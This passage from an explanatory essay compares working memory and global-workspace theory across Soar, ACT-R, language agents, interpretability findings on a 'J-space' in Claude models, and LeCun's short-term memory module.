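4. The column now has an answer, so the agent moves on to the next one.

To add two digits, an ACT-R model queries long-term memory, but the answer arrives in a buffer that every rule can read, including rules that had nothing to do with the query. Soar's version needs no query because the agent has about a hundred addition facts in working memory at once. Psychologists wouldn't say that a person adding two digits has the whole addition table in working memory.

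If the digits were 8 and 5, the agent would also have to remember to carry the 1. Soar can keep the 1 in working memory indefinitely. An ACT-R model must either keep it in a slot of a chunk that stays in a buffer or let it go into declarative memory, where retrieval may fail. This makes ACT-R less convenient for engineers but more useful for explaining why people forget to carry.

### How the three stores compare

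| | CTM | Soar | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | One chunk | No limit | One chunk in each buffer |
| What competes | Chunks, to enter STM | Operators, for selection | Rules, to fire, and stored facts, for retrieval |
| How long content lasts | One tick in STM, permanently in the processors | Until its support disappears or something removes it | Until something overwrites or clears it |
| Who reads it | All processors receive each chunk | All rules can test every entry | All rules can test every buffer |

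Of the three designs, only the CTM makes all new content compete for a single place. In Soar, sensory data and conclusions enter working memory without competing. In ACT-R, facts compete with each other for the retrieval buffer, but not with sounds or goals, which each have their own buffer.

### Does a store that every rule can read broadcast its contents?

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that Soar and ACT-R already implement the global workspace. Both architectures let modules that are otherwise closed off from each other read the contents of a store. They also restrict access, ACT-R by limiting its buffers and Soar by selecting one operator per cycle.

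Blum and Blum quote Baars as naming Anderson, along with Newell and Simon, among the sources of his global workspace theory. Anderson identifies consciousness with the contents of ACT-R's buffers in a 2007 passage quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Anderson & Lebiere (2003) quotes* (2009), a page for a course on consciousness. He calls this ACT-R's version of global workspace theory and is "willing to declare ACT-R conscious", though he doubts that the word adds much to our understanding of the mind.

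The strongest technical point in favour is that rules don't have to query working memory. When a 7 appears there, Soar checks it against all the rules and fires any whose conditions are now met. A rule for recognising a friend's birth year could therefore respond to the last four digits of a phone number, even if the agent's task was only to dial it. This process is much closer to broadcast than a store that has to be queried. IDA's codelets are small programs much like rules, and they receive its broadcasts in a similar way, so someone who counts codelets as an audience should probably count rules too.

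A sceptic can reply that the rules all belong to one module. *A Case for AI Consciousness* defines broadcast more strictly and requires the workspace to send its contents to a wide range of modules, which then process them in parallel. In Soar and ACT-R, the vision and motor modules don't receive the 7 when it appears. A rule has to send each module its own command, which contains only what the rule puts in it.

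The sceptic's reply has exceptions. Soar's episodic memory automatically records everything in the main part of working memory. In ACT-R, the contents of the buffers make related facts in declarative memory more active. Laird adds that ACT-R can retrieve a fact without a request if the fact is active enough and the retrieval buffer is empty, so the friend's birth year could come up this way. Even so, two or three receivers are far fewer than the "wide range of modules" that *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) requires.

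Selection is a bigger problem, at least for Soar. The spotlight in Baars's theatre covers only a small part of working memory, but Soar's rules can read all of its working memory at once, and Soar narrows only when it has to choose what to do. Software can compare thousands of entries with thousands of rules, so it can avoid the trade-off that Baars used to explain why consciousness is narrow.

This suggests that the best candidate for a workspace in Soar is the selected operator, not working memory. Each state has only one selected operator, which wins a competition and can be detected by every rule. It can also carry content, such as which block to move. But an operator represents a step to take, and someone can be conscious of a star without acting. Laird also classifies operators as part of the machinery for using skills, separate from the agent's knowledge of its situation.

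ACT-R has a better claim because its buffers are small, but its supporters disagree about which contents are conscious. In 2003, Anderson and Christian Lebiere wrote that ACT-R is aware of the buffers "only as they are used by the production rules". On that view, a chunk that no rule is using would be outside awareness. In *Consciousness in the ACT-R architecture*, Taatgen instead counts the contents of all the buffers as conscious, and suspects that visual awareness extends beyond the single item in the visual buffer. He compares ACT-R with Ray Jackendoff's theory, which Prinz also draws on, that people are conscious of an intermediate level of processing, but he doesn't mention the global workspace.

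A loose enough definition of a workspace will include programs that have little to do with minds. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) interprets Hyper, a program that proves theorems in logic, as an instance of global workspace theory, although its developers didn't design it as a model of consciousness. A stricter definition, requiring limited capacity, competition between contents and delivery to many separate modules, includes the Conscious Turing Machine but excludes Soar. ACT-R meets the capacity requirement and only partly meets the other two.

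Laird has imagined a hybrid that combines Soar's operators with a small working memory like ACT-R's. This would give Soar the limited capacity it lacks, but Laird leaves open whether the hybrid could still support Soar's more complex reasoning. To turn it into a global workspace in the strict sense, a designer would also have to make sights, memories and goals compete for the same few slots, and send the winners to every module instead of only to the rules.

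## Language models and agents, with stored context and a J-space

Soar and ACT-R use if-then rules to act on the contents of working memory. Many newer agents instead use a language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it. A program around the model keeps records of what the agent has seen and planned, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input.

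An agent built on a language model can hold a phone number in the files of the program around the model, in the text the model is reading, or in the model's internal activity. Some researchers have looked for a global workspace in the program, and others have looked inside the model.

### Working memory in a language agent

In 2023 Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and their co-authors proposed CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents), a framework that describes these agents in terms borrowed from architectures like Soar. In CoALA, an agent has long-term memories for past events, facts and skills, and a working memory for whatever it needs for its current decision, including recent observations, goals, retrieved facts and intermediate conclusions. Working memory persists between calls to the language model.

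Suppose a user asks an agent to call a plumber. The program puts the request in working memory, retrieves the plumber's number from long-term memory and adds that too. It then builds a prompt from some of these entries, sends it to the language model and saves the useful parts of the reply as new entries.

The CoALA paper calls working memory the hub that connects an agent's components. But the model receives only what the program puts in the prompt, so a phone number can be in working memory without being available to the model. The program can give each component just the entries it needs, so working memory doesn't have to broadcast its contents to all of them.

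### The argument that language agents nearly have a workspace

In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that if global workspace theory is correct, programmers could easily make language agents conscious. They think the theory requires four things:

1. The system has modules that work in parallel.
2. The modules' contents compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the current state of the workspace influence the outcome.
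3. The workspace maintains and manipulates its contents, partly to keep them coherent.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results to sufficiently many modules.

Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a memory stream, a text file that records its observations, beliefs and plans. The memory stream is the closest thing these agents have to a workspace, since perception, planning and action all go through it.

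A retrieval function ranks the entries in the memory stream by recency, importance and relevance to the current situation, and only the highest-ranked entries reach the language model. Suppose an agent's sink is leaking, and each entry gets a score from 0 to 1 for each of these qualities, in that order. A plumber's number that the agent saved weeks ago might score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, for a total of 1.4. A memory of this morning's breakfast might score 0.9, 0.1 and 0, for a total of 1.0, so the plumber's number ranks higher.

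Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Smallville agents probably don't meet the conditions. Everything an agent perceives enters its memory stream without competing, and it's unclear whether the agents have separate modules. The retrieval function is a bottleneck, but it limits what leaves the memory stream rather than what enters it.

They therefore propose a design with separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, all connected to a central workspace. A competition function periodically selects 50 items: the ten most salient perceptions, and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that rank highest on the three qualities. The workspace uses these items to make plans and sends the results back to the belief and planning modules. An optional refresh function makes new items compete with those already in the workspace, so that it never holds more than 50.

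Some would say these conditions are too lenient. A 2023 list by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues requires limited capacity and broadcast to every module, but the proposed design sends nothing back to perception. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply with thought experiments. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would be conscious of more rather than lose consciousness. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a store of ten thousand items could serve as a workspace. Baars argued that consciousness is narrow because its contents must reach many receivers at once, and Franklin's group doubted that simple processors could handle a long message.

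Another objection is that a tiny program could meet the same four conditions, although hardly anyone would call it conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents are less vulnerable to this objection than older systems such as IDA, because they can do much more. But those abilities come mostly from the language model, which they treat as a single component that processes information. If the model has a workspace of its own, an agent could have one without any change to the surrounding program.

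### The context

A language model's context is all the tokens it has received or written so far, up to a maximum length. The model processes each token in a series of layers, and at every layer attention queries the earlier positions, so the context works as a key-value memory, like LeCun's short-term memory module. A phone number at the start of a long conversation stays there without rehearsal, and attention can in principle retrieve it exactly.

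Each token position also has its own vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Later layers can read what earlier ones wrote without a query, so the residual stream is a more natural place than the context to look for a broadcast. But later layers can read everything in the vector this way, including details such as the current word's part of speech. As with Soar's working memory, a store's contents don't all count as a workspace just because many processes can read them.

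In July 2026, a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a small part of the residual stream behaves much like a global workspace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) calls this part the J-space. It contains the internal representations that a model is poised to put into words, whether or not it does so.

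### How the Jacobian lens finds the J-space

The researchers found the J-space with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream at one layer, and the output is the residual stream at the final layer, which the model uses to compute a score for every token it could produce.

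For each layer, the researchers measured these effects on the current position and all later ones and averaged them over a thousand texts. Suppose strengthening a pattern by one small unit raises the score of "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three unrelated texts. The average is 2, so the pattern generally makes the model more likely to say "spider". If another pattern raises the score by 6 in one text and lowers it by 3 in the other two, its average is 0. That pattern affects what the model says in particular texts but has no general link to the word.

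To read a vector *h*, the lens calculates

softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

where *J* is the average Jacobian for that layer, norm rescales the result, and *W* is the model's own table for turning final vectors into token scores. The result is a ranked list of tokens. The J-space consists of the vectors that can be built by adding together a small number of these token patterns, usually no more than 25.

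The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and show the next token in the last few. In between, they often include concepts that appear in neither the text nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, describes a small test with Gemma, an open model with 34 layers. After the words "the animal that spins webs has", the lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. An older method, which reads every layer as if it were the last one, showed "spider" only after layer 26.

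### Holding a concept in mind

Most of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence, and partway through the word "crookedly" the lens showed "orange" and "lemon". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". These concepts almost never appeared without an instruction. A concept appeared more often when they told the model to ignore it than when they didn't mention it, much as people who are told not to think about a white bear tend to think about one.

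The arithmetic meets the usual requirement that working memory must manipulate information as well as store it. It's less clear that the model holds anything from one token to the next. The instruction stays in the context, so attention could retrieve it again at every token, as a person might keep glancing at a note. Gurnee and colleagues write that the J-space doesn't need to maintain information over time because of attention.

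Another experiment shows how the two can work together. The researchers told the model they might inject a thought into its activity, then added the pattern for a word such as "lightning" while it read the question. When the model later had to report a thought, it named the injected word in most trials. It didn't say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the pattern wasn't just making the model say the word.

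The report depended on a few attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between positions. The researchers identified the 1% of heads in the middle layers that were best at copying J-space patterns. Switching these off reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it. J-space content can therefore remain in the context after the model has gone on to process other things, and return when it is needed.

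### Swapping an intermediate step

To say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a model must first identify the animal as a spider. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the model's "spider" and "ant" patterns, and its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unstated intermediate step produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

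The researchers also tested whether swapping parts of the residual stream outside the J-space would change the model's answers as often. They located each unspoken concept without using the lens and split its representation into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer to 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed 28% of answers, and only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space at later layers.

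A workspace should also make the same content available for many purposes. The same edit, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that the answers could not all have changed if each type of question drew on its own stored record of the country.

In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were weak in the J-space before the swap, especially number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may be poor at finding them.

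Some information guides the model without entering the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of equal width, it has to track the number of characters in each line, but no numbers appear in the lens output. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same edit did not change where the model broke its lines.

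### Removing the J-space

The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every position, across a band of layers. They left in place the patterns for tokens the model was likely to output next, so that the removal wouldn't just block its answers.

With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets were worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

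On school mathematics problems, removing the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the written steps, which stay in the context, replace what the J-space would otherwise have to hold. Similarly, a person who writes down the 1 they have to carry in a sum doesn't need to remember it.

So a model can have access to a huge amount of information while only a little of it is ready for general use. The table compares the stores in a typical language agent.

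| | Agent's files | Context | J-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Observations, plans and conclusions as text | All tokens so far, and what the model computed at each one | Concepts the model is poised to put into words |
| Capacity | Set by the programmer, often very large | Up to a maximum length | About 25 patterns at each position |
| How long content lasts | Until the program deletes it | Until the conversation ends or the program removes it | One pass through the layers, though attention can retrieve it later |
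| How processes get it | The program searches for entries and adds them to the prompt | Attention sends a query | Later layers read it without a query |

### How many ideas fit

Gurnee and colleagues estimated the capacity of the J-space by adding patterns to their reconstruction of a vector until the next one helped no more than a random pattern would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 patterns, which together explained less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

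Psychologists usually estimate that people can hold three or four items in working memory, so 25 seems high. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suspect that the method inflates the number, because several tokens can describe one object or scene. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, which Anthropic invited, suggests that the J-space might hold a single "state of mind" rather than dozens of separate contents.

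An experiment with lists of 80 words mostly supports them. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. Earlier words dropped out as new ones arrived. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was in the J-space after the first few words, including animals the model hadn't read yet. The model was evidently representing the category "animal" by activating many of its members. Most of the animals disappeared from the J-space after a single colour word.

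It isn't clear which of these numbers to compare with the human figure of three or four. Six is the count across all the middle layers, which work one after another, so the model may never use all six at the same stage. But words that drop out of the J-space are still in the context, where attention can retrieve them, while a person who forgets a word from a list of 80 has no such record.

The model can hold two concepts in the J-space at once, but it has trouble solving a multi-step problem while holding another concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss of performance as moderate and see it as a sign of limited capacity, though they are unsure whether the limit resembles the human one.

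### Bridging a gap

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test based on conditioning, in which people or animals learn that one event predicts another. People can learn that a sound predicts a puff of air to the eye without being aware of the connection if the sound is still playing when the puff comes, but they have to be aware of it if the sound ends a second or two earlier. Under their theory, this is because only conscious information can stay active across the gap, which is close to the claim they made in 2001.

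Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, suggested a version for language models. The model reads sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For instance, every sequence that begins with "violin" ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were next to each other.

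Dehaene and Naccache call this very promising but give no figures. The result is also harder to interpret than it would be in people. "Violin" stays in the model's context however long the gap is, so the model shouldn't need to keep it active. The J-space might instead help the model identify a distant word as relevant and retrieve it. Prediction across a gap may also just be harder, and any comparable damage might affect it first.

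The commentary lists other differences from human memory:

- The brain's workspace can sustain a content through loops of activity. A language model has no such loops within one pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache think that two things may partly make up for this: successive layers can act like successive moments, and the model reads its own output back in.
- All past tokens are equally available to attention, even those from far back. They suspect that this gives the model a very different sense of time.
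- The model has no lasting episodic memory, because a conversation doesn't change its long-term connections.

A language agent can partly make up for the missing episodic memory by saving past events in files, as the Smallville agents do. But a saved event can affect the model only after the program puts it back in the context. Gurnee and colleagues compare the context to activity-silent memory in the brain. The comparison seems apt, though the context is far larger and more reliable.

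### Is the J-space one workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache regard the J-space as a close analogue of their workspace. At first they objected that nobody had shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of a content into the workspace. In response, Gurnee and colleagues fed Sonnet 4.5 mixtures of two country names. In the early layers, the model's activity reflected the mixture's proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a step towards showing ignition, though they aren't neutral judges, since the findings support their own theory.

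Other invited experts were more cautious. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Long and two co-authors distinguish three claims. They think the evidence is strong for the weakest claim, that some representations in the model are widely usable. The next is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace in the sense of global workspace theory, which connects separate modules and broadcasts to all of them.

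Butlin and colleagues aren't convinced of the second claim. Some representations might be usable because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little connection between the two. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next processing step amplifies J-space patterns up to about ten times as much as random ones, and they treat this as a sign of broadcast. But the lens selects patterns for their effect on later output, so Butlin and colleagues would expect these patterns to be influential even if each worked through a different mechanism. As for the third claim, nobody has shown that the rest of the model consists of separate modules.

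Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is persuaded that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results. He calls it a kind of "working memory" and takes no strong position on whether it is a global workspace. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. Swapping contents had a weak effect on what the model reported, and the test of holding a concept in mind worked moderately well. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda says that mistakes in the replication or the use of a weaker model could have caused this.

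Their replication also raises a doubt about the swaps. The patterns for France and Paris may be so similar that replacing one partly replaces the other, in which case the model wouldn't need to go from the country to its capital. Gurnee and colleagues argue against this for Claude, because swapping the intermediate step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy to require a separate step.

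The division between flexible and automatic tasks is also partly circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could count as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space, so by definition no automatic task could need it. They admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they don't know what causes a content to enter it.

The lens may mismeasure capacity. Dehaene and Naccache think it overcounts contents, because several tokens can express one idea. Butlin and colleagues worry that it may undercount them, because it misses concepts that have no single token.

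It also lists concepts without showing how they fit together. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't reveal whether the model has connected them, and a list can't represent the order of 1, 3, 1. The J-space may hold new combinations of concepts, as Baddeley's episodic buffer does, but researchers would need a different tool to find out.

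## Which role LeCun's short-term memory module plays

LeCun's short-term memory module and a language model's context are both key-value memories, but this doesn't tell us which human store the module resembles, if any. What the agent uses the module for is better evidence, and we can see most of those uses by following a single decision.

### One planning episode

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup behind a glass. Its actor proposes three plans of three actions each. The world model predicts the state after each action, and the cost module scores that state. For simplicity, assume the critic's output is always zero, so each score is just the intrinsic cost.

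| Plan | Cost after action 1 | Cost after action 2 | Cost after action 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach straight for the cup and knock the glass over | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Go around the glass | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Move the glass aside first | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

LeCun's account of planning leaves some uses of the module unclear. In this log of the episode, "possibly" marks those uses.

| Stage | Writes to the module | Reads from the module | What the agent holds elsewhere |
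|---|---|---|---|
| The robot looks at the table | The current state and its cost | Possibly a query about something the camera can't see | The current state vector |
| The world model simulates the plans | Possibly nine predicted states | Possibly a query for each prediction | The proposed actions and three chains of predicted states |
| The cost module scores the plans | Possibly the cost of each predicted state | None | The totals of 9, 4 and 6 |
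| The actor picks the plan that costs 4 and sends its first action | None | None | The chosen plan |
| The arm moves | States and their costs | None | The new current state |
| The critic trains, perhaps much later | None | A past state and a later intrinsic cost | The critic's parameters |

The episode adds four records if the agent stores only the current state and the three predicted states of the chosen plan, or ten if the agent stores every prediction.

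Either way, the comparison that decides what the robot does takes place outside the module. The records contain the costs of single states, and LeCun doesn't mention storing the totals. The agent would have trouble calculating the totals from the records, because each record contains a time, a state and a cost but doesn't identify the plan it came from. A query for the cost after the third action could match three records, with costs of 4, 1 and 1, and return their average of 2.

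The actor can also improve a plan gradually by calculating how a small change in each action would affect the total. The agent has to keep the whole chain of predictions until this calculation is finished. The chain therefore also serves as a temporary store, although LeCun doesn't draw it as a module.

Suppose someone disconnects the memory module just after the robot looks at the table. If the world model doesn't need to query the module, the robot still compares the three totals and goes around the glass, but the critic later has nothing to learn from. If the world model does need to query it, the robot might also forget a second glass hidden behind a jug and choose a worse plan.

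### Workspace, working memory or episodic buffer?

The strongest argument for calling the module a global workspace is that several modules share it and it holds the agent's picture of the present alongside possible futures. A cup the robot sees and a collision it only imagines can be in the same store, where both the world model and the policy module can retrieve them. But the memory module releases its contents only in response to a query. When the world model predicts that a glass will fall, the memory module doesn't send that prediction to perception, which might otherwise look more closely at the glass.

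LeCun connects consciousness with other parts of his design. He suggests that people can perform only one "conscious" reasoning task at a time because the brain has a single world model, and he speculates that what he calls the illusion of consciousness could be a side effect of something like the configurator. He also briefly mentions two kinds of consciousness that Dehaene and his co-workers distinguish. They use C1 for information that is globally available, which is what the workspace provides, but LeCun relates it to the modulation of attention. He compares C2, which is self-monitoring, to the configurator's job. He doesn't mention the memory module in either passage, and he declines to guess whether a machine built to his design could be conscious.

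LeCun comes closer to calling the module a working memory in a section on what the design lacks, where he writes that earlier memory networks could use an associative memory as a working memory for beliefs about the world. He admits that how his own module might represent such beliefs is "somewhat fuzzy", and that this may be hard to get working for complex planning. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the module as tracking the current and predicted world state and the associated costs. This summary leaves out past states, which makes the module sound even more like a working memory.

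The module would meet Nobre's definition of working memory, which requires only temporary storage that guides behaviour. The main difficulty with calling it working memory is that other modules do the manipulation. The world model simulates moving the glass, the cost module evaluates the result, and the memory module at most stores it. LeCun also sets no limit on the module's capacity. In the slides for an April 2026 lecture, he still presents the 2022 architecture as his long-term vision and says that his company's systems should have four kinds of persistent memory: factual, working, episodic and procedural. His planning diagram has a single element labelled "memory", and he doesn't specify in the slides which of the four kinds it provides.

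Baddeley's episodic buffer fits better in one respect. In the current version of his model, the buffer passively receives combinations that other systems have formed, and LeCun's module similarly receives states from perception and the world model. LeCun's module can also hold a combination that the robot has never encountered, such as this particular glass lying on its side.

Baddeley's group infers that the episodic buffer holds only one or two items, and that these are what the person is aware of. LeCun's module could gain ten records from one attempt to pick up a cup, and none of them has a special status. The current state vector matches the buffer more closely. It binds what the robot perceives into one representation, and a new one replaces it when the scene changes.

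### A store of episodes, used for training

LeCun himself compares the module to the hippocampus, and the log supports the comparison. The module can store an event and its time after a single occurrence, and return it later in response to a partial cue. It would then work like IDA's transient episodic memory, which stores recent conscious contents. *MIRA* (2019) describes this store as one of several that update the agent's model of its current situation in LIDA, IDA's successor. The world model's queries could update the situation model of LeCun's robot in the same way.

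Research on animals strengthens the parallel. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, review evidence that resting rodents reactivate the brain cells that represent places they have just visited. The cells fire in the original order or in reverse, usually much faster than the animal moved. Researchers have linked this replay to near-term planning and to updating estimates of how good or bad a situation is, the kind of estimates LeCun's critic has to learn to make. Replay during sleep can also include new combinations of experiences, so a memory store that mixes real and imagined states has some precedent in animals.

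Unlike IDA's transient episodic memory, which receives only contents that have won the competition for the workspace, LeCun's module may receive the predicted states from all three plans, including the two that the robot rejected. His module also has no stated rate of decay, whereas IDA's memory loses its contents over hours.

In reinforcement learning, a replay buffer supports this kind of learning by storing past experience for a program to train on. An entry typically contains a state, the action the program took, the reward it received and the next state. The program adds entries as it acts and trains on batches drawn from the buffer, often at random, so it can learn from the same experience many times. Random batches also break up long runs of nearly identical examples, such as those a robot collects while crossing a room.

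Some programs use prioritized experience replay, in which the chance of replaying an experience depends on how wrong the program's prediction was. If three experiences had errors of 5, 3 and 2 and the chances were proportional to the errors, the program would pick the first one half the time.

LeCun's module could be called a replay buffer because training the critic is the only use of it that he specifies in any detail. He even gives "subsequent training of the critic" as the reason for storing states and energies during planning. His records differ slightly from standard replay buffer entries, since they contain costs instead of rewards and don't always include an action.

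A bigger difference is that programs don't normally use a replay buffer to choose their next action, whereas LeCun's policy module and world model can both query the short-term memory. If someone disconnected an ordinary replay buffer while a robot was reaching for a cup, the robot's behavior wouldn't change until its next round of training.

In LeCun's agent, the world model simulates the future, not the short-term memory module. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, distinguish replay, which repeats past events, from preplay, which simulates future ones in a limited setting. They argue that agents that can only replay the past adapt poorly to new situations. LeCun's agent can do more than replay the past, but only because of its world model. The memory module could store the results of both replay and preplay.

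Of the five readings, the module looks most like a store of episodes that doubles as a replay buffer. "Short-term" is probably the most misleading part of its name. The 2026 blueprint by Dupoux and colleagues includes an "episodic memory buffer" that stores raw or processed data and replays it. The blueprint describes a different architecture, so it isn't evidence of what LeCun meant in 2022, but its name for a similar component is more accurate.

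Global workspace theories also distinguish the workspace from a store of episodes. Dehaene and Naccache noted that language models can approximate the workspace without an enduring episodic memory. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) explains how engineers could build a workspace from neural networks, and lists long-term memory storage among the specialised modules that it might connect. LeCun's module would also be one of these specialised modules, which correspond to the audience in Baars's theatre metaphor.

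### Four indicators of a workspace

No one appears to have published a test of LeCun's memory module against workspace theory. Dupoux and colleagues mention his architecture and workspace architectures in the same passage, as two attempts to make learning systems more flexible. They attribute his design's flexibility to the configurator and don't discuss the memory module.

In 2023, Butlin, Long and their co-authors derived four indicators from global workspace theory, each of which builds on the ones before it. They returned to the method in 2025 in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*. They use such indicators to adjust how confident people should be that a whole system is conscious. The table applies the four to the narrower question of whether the memory module is a workspace.

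| Indicator | Does LeCun's memory module meet it? |
|---|---|
| Several specialised systems that can work in parallel | The agent has specialised modules, but this is true whatever the memory module does |
| A workspace with limited capacity, and attention that selects what enters | No. There is no limit on entries and no stated competition to write |
| Global broadcast, so that every module can use the contents | No. Several modules can query the store, but it doesn't deliver its contents to all of them |
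| Attention that depends on the system's current state and lets the workspace query modules in turn | No. Modules query the memory, but it doesn't query them |

Butlin and his co-authors define broadcast as the availability of information to all modules. They also require every module to take input from the workspace, including the modules that process sensory input, and LeCun describes no route from the memory module back to perception. Someone could challenge the verdict on broadcast by arguing that content is available to any module that can query the memory, but this argument doesn't address the missing route to perception.

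Reading by query is compatible with a global workspace. VanRullen and Kanai propose that a workspace could use similar matching to decide what enters. The workspace would send out a query based on the current task, and each specialised module would offer a key. If the robot's task were to find the cup, the vision module's key might match best, so its content would enter the workspace and go out to the other modules. A sudden loud noise would have a "master key" that let it enter whatever the query was. LeCun's memory uses similar arithmetic, but the modules send the queries and the memory returns stored content.

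The capacity requirement may be too strict for machines. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that a selective clearing house keeps the human brain's limited systems from being overloaded with information, but he writes that it's not obvious an AI system would need one to be conscious. This is a fair objection to using the indicator as a test of consciousness. Even without the capacity requirement, though, the module would still fail on broadcast and on querying other modules.

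### What would make it a workspace?

LeCun could reply that he never specified the module in enough detail to fail such a test. An engineer could give it four slots and connect it to every other module without contradicting much of what he wrote. This is true, and it means that the verdict applies to the module as he describes it, not to every system that someone might build from his paper. But the same reply works against calling it a workspace, since the features that would make it one are exactly those he left out. Four additions would change the verdict:

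- A cap on entries. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes an agent whose workspace has four slots by default, each holding a vector of 16 numbers. With a similar cap, LeCun's module couldn't keep all ten records from the episode with the cup. A cap alone would only make it a small store, though, since it could still answer each module separately.
- Competition to write. If the module simply dropped its oldest record whenever a new one arrived, the cap would limit its contents without selecting them. Records could instead compete on how surprising they are or how much they matter for the task. The predicted collision might then get a slot while an uneventful movement of the arm didn't.
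- Delivery to every module. The store would have to send out the collision as soon as it entered, so that perception could check the position of the glass while the actor looked for another route. The modules would also need a format that they can all use. VanRullen and Kanai would train the workspace to translate between the modules' internal codes, partly by checking that a translation into another code and back returns the original.
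- Control of reading by the configurator. To meet the fourth indicator, the configurator would have to use what is in the store to decide which module to consult next. With the collision in the store, it might ask perception how far the glass is from the cup, then ask the world model whether the arm would fit between them.

Delivering records to the other modules matters most, because it distinguishes broadcast from retrieval by query. Without a cap, however, delivery would flood those modules with old records, so the additions only work together.

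LeCun's design already has much of what a global workspace needs. The configurator takes input from all the other modules and can route signals and focus attention. The blueprint by Dupoux and colleagues goes further and lets a central controller, System M, connect the other systems to episodic memory or disconnect them. However, System M doesn't process the data itself, and connecting a memory to one system is different from sending the same content to all of them, as a global workspace does.

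LeCun seems to want the module to have a large capacity, unlike a workspace. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) lists persistent memory among the things that advanced AI needs, specifically "large-scale associative memories". A cap of four entries would also make the module unsuitable for training the critic, its clearest purpose. If every attempt to pick up a cup produced up to ten records, a four-slot module would often lose a state before the later cost arrived. An engineer who wanted a workspace in this architecture would do better to add one and leave the existing module as a store of episodes.

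Disconnecting the short-term memory module would be a good test of what it does, however the engineer built it. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* removed the entire workspace from a version of its agent that also monitored itself. The agent's confidence then no longer distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. This is unsurprising because the monitor had nothing left to monitor, but the same method could show whether a planner needs its memory while it acts or only when it trains.

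### A role spread over several modules

Each human system may not match a single module in LeCun's agent. Baddeley's working memory has several components, and LeCun's agent could divide the same work differently. Suppose the agent has to convert a phone number to international format. Perception puts the digits into the current state vector. The configurator, whose role LeCun describes as executive control, sets up the other modules for the task. The world model predicts the converted number. The memory module keeps the original in case the agent needs it again.

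On this view, the agent has a working memory, and the memory module is one part of it. This seems more accurate than calling the module a working memory that lacks manipulation. It also explains why the module is so hard to classify on its own, since psychologists' definitions of working memory usually cover both storage and control. But the claim becomes harder to test, because almost any planner has parts that store information, change what is stored and set goals, and a designer could call those parts a working memory.

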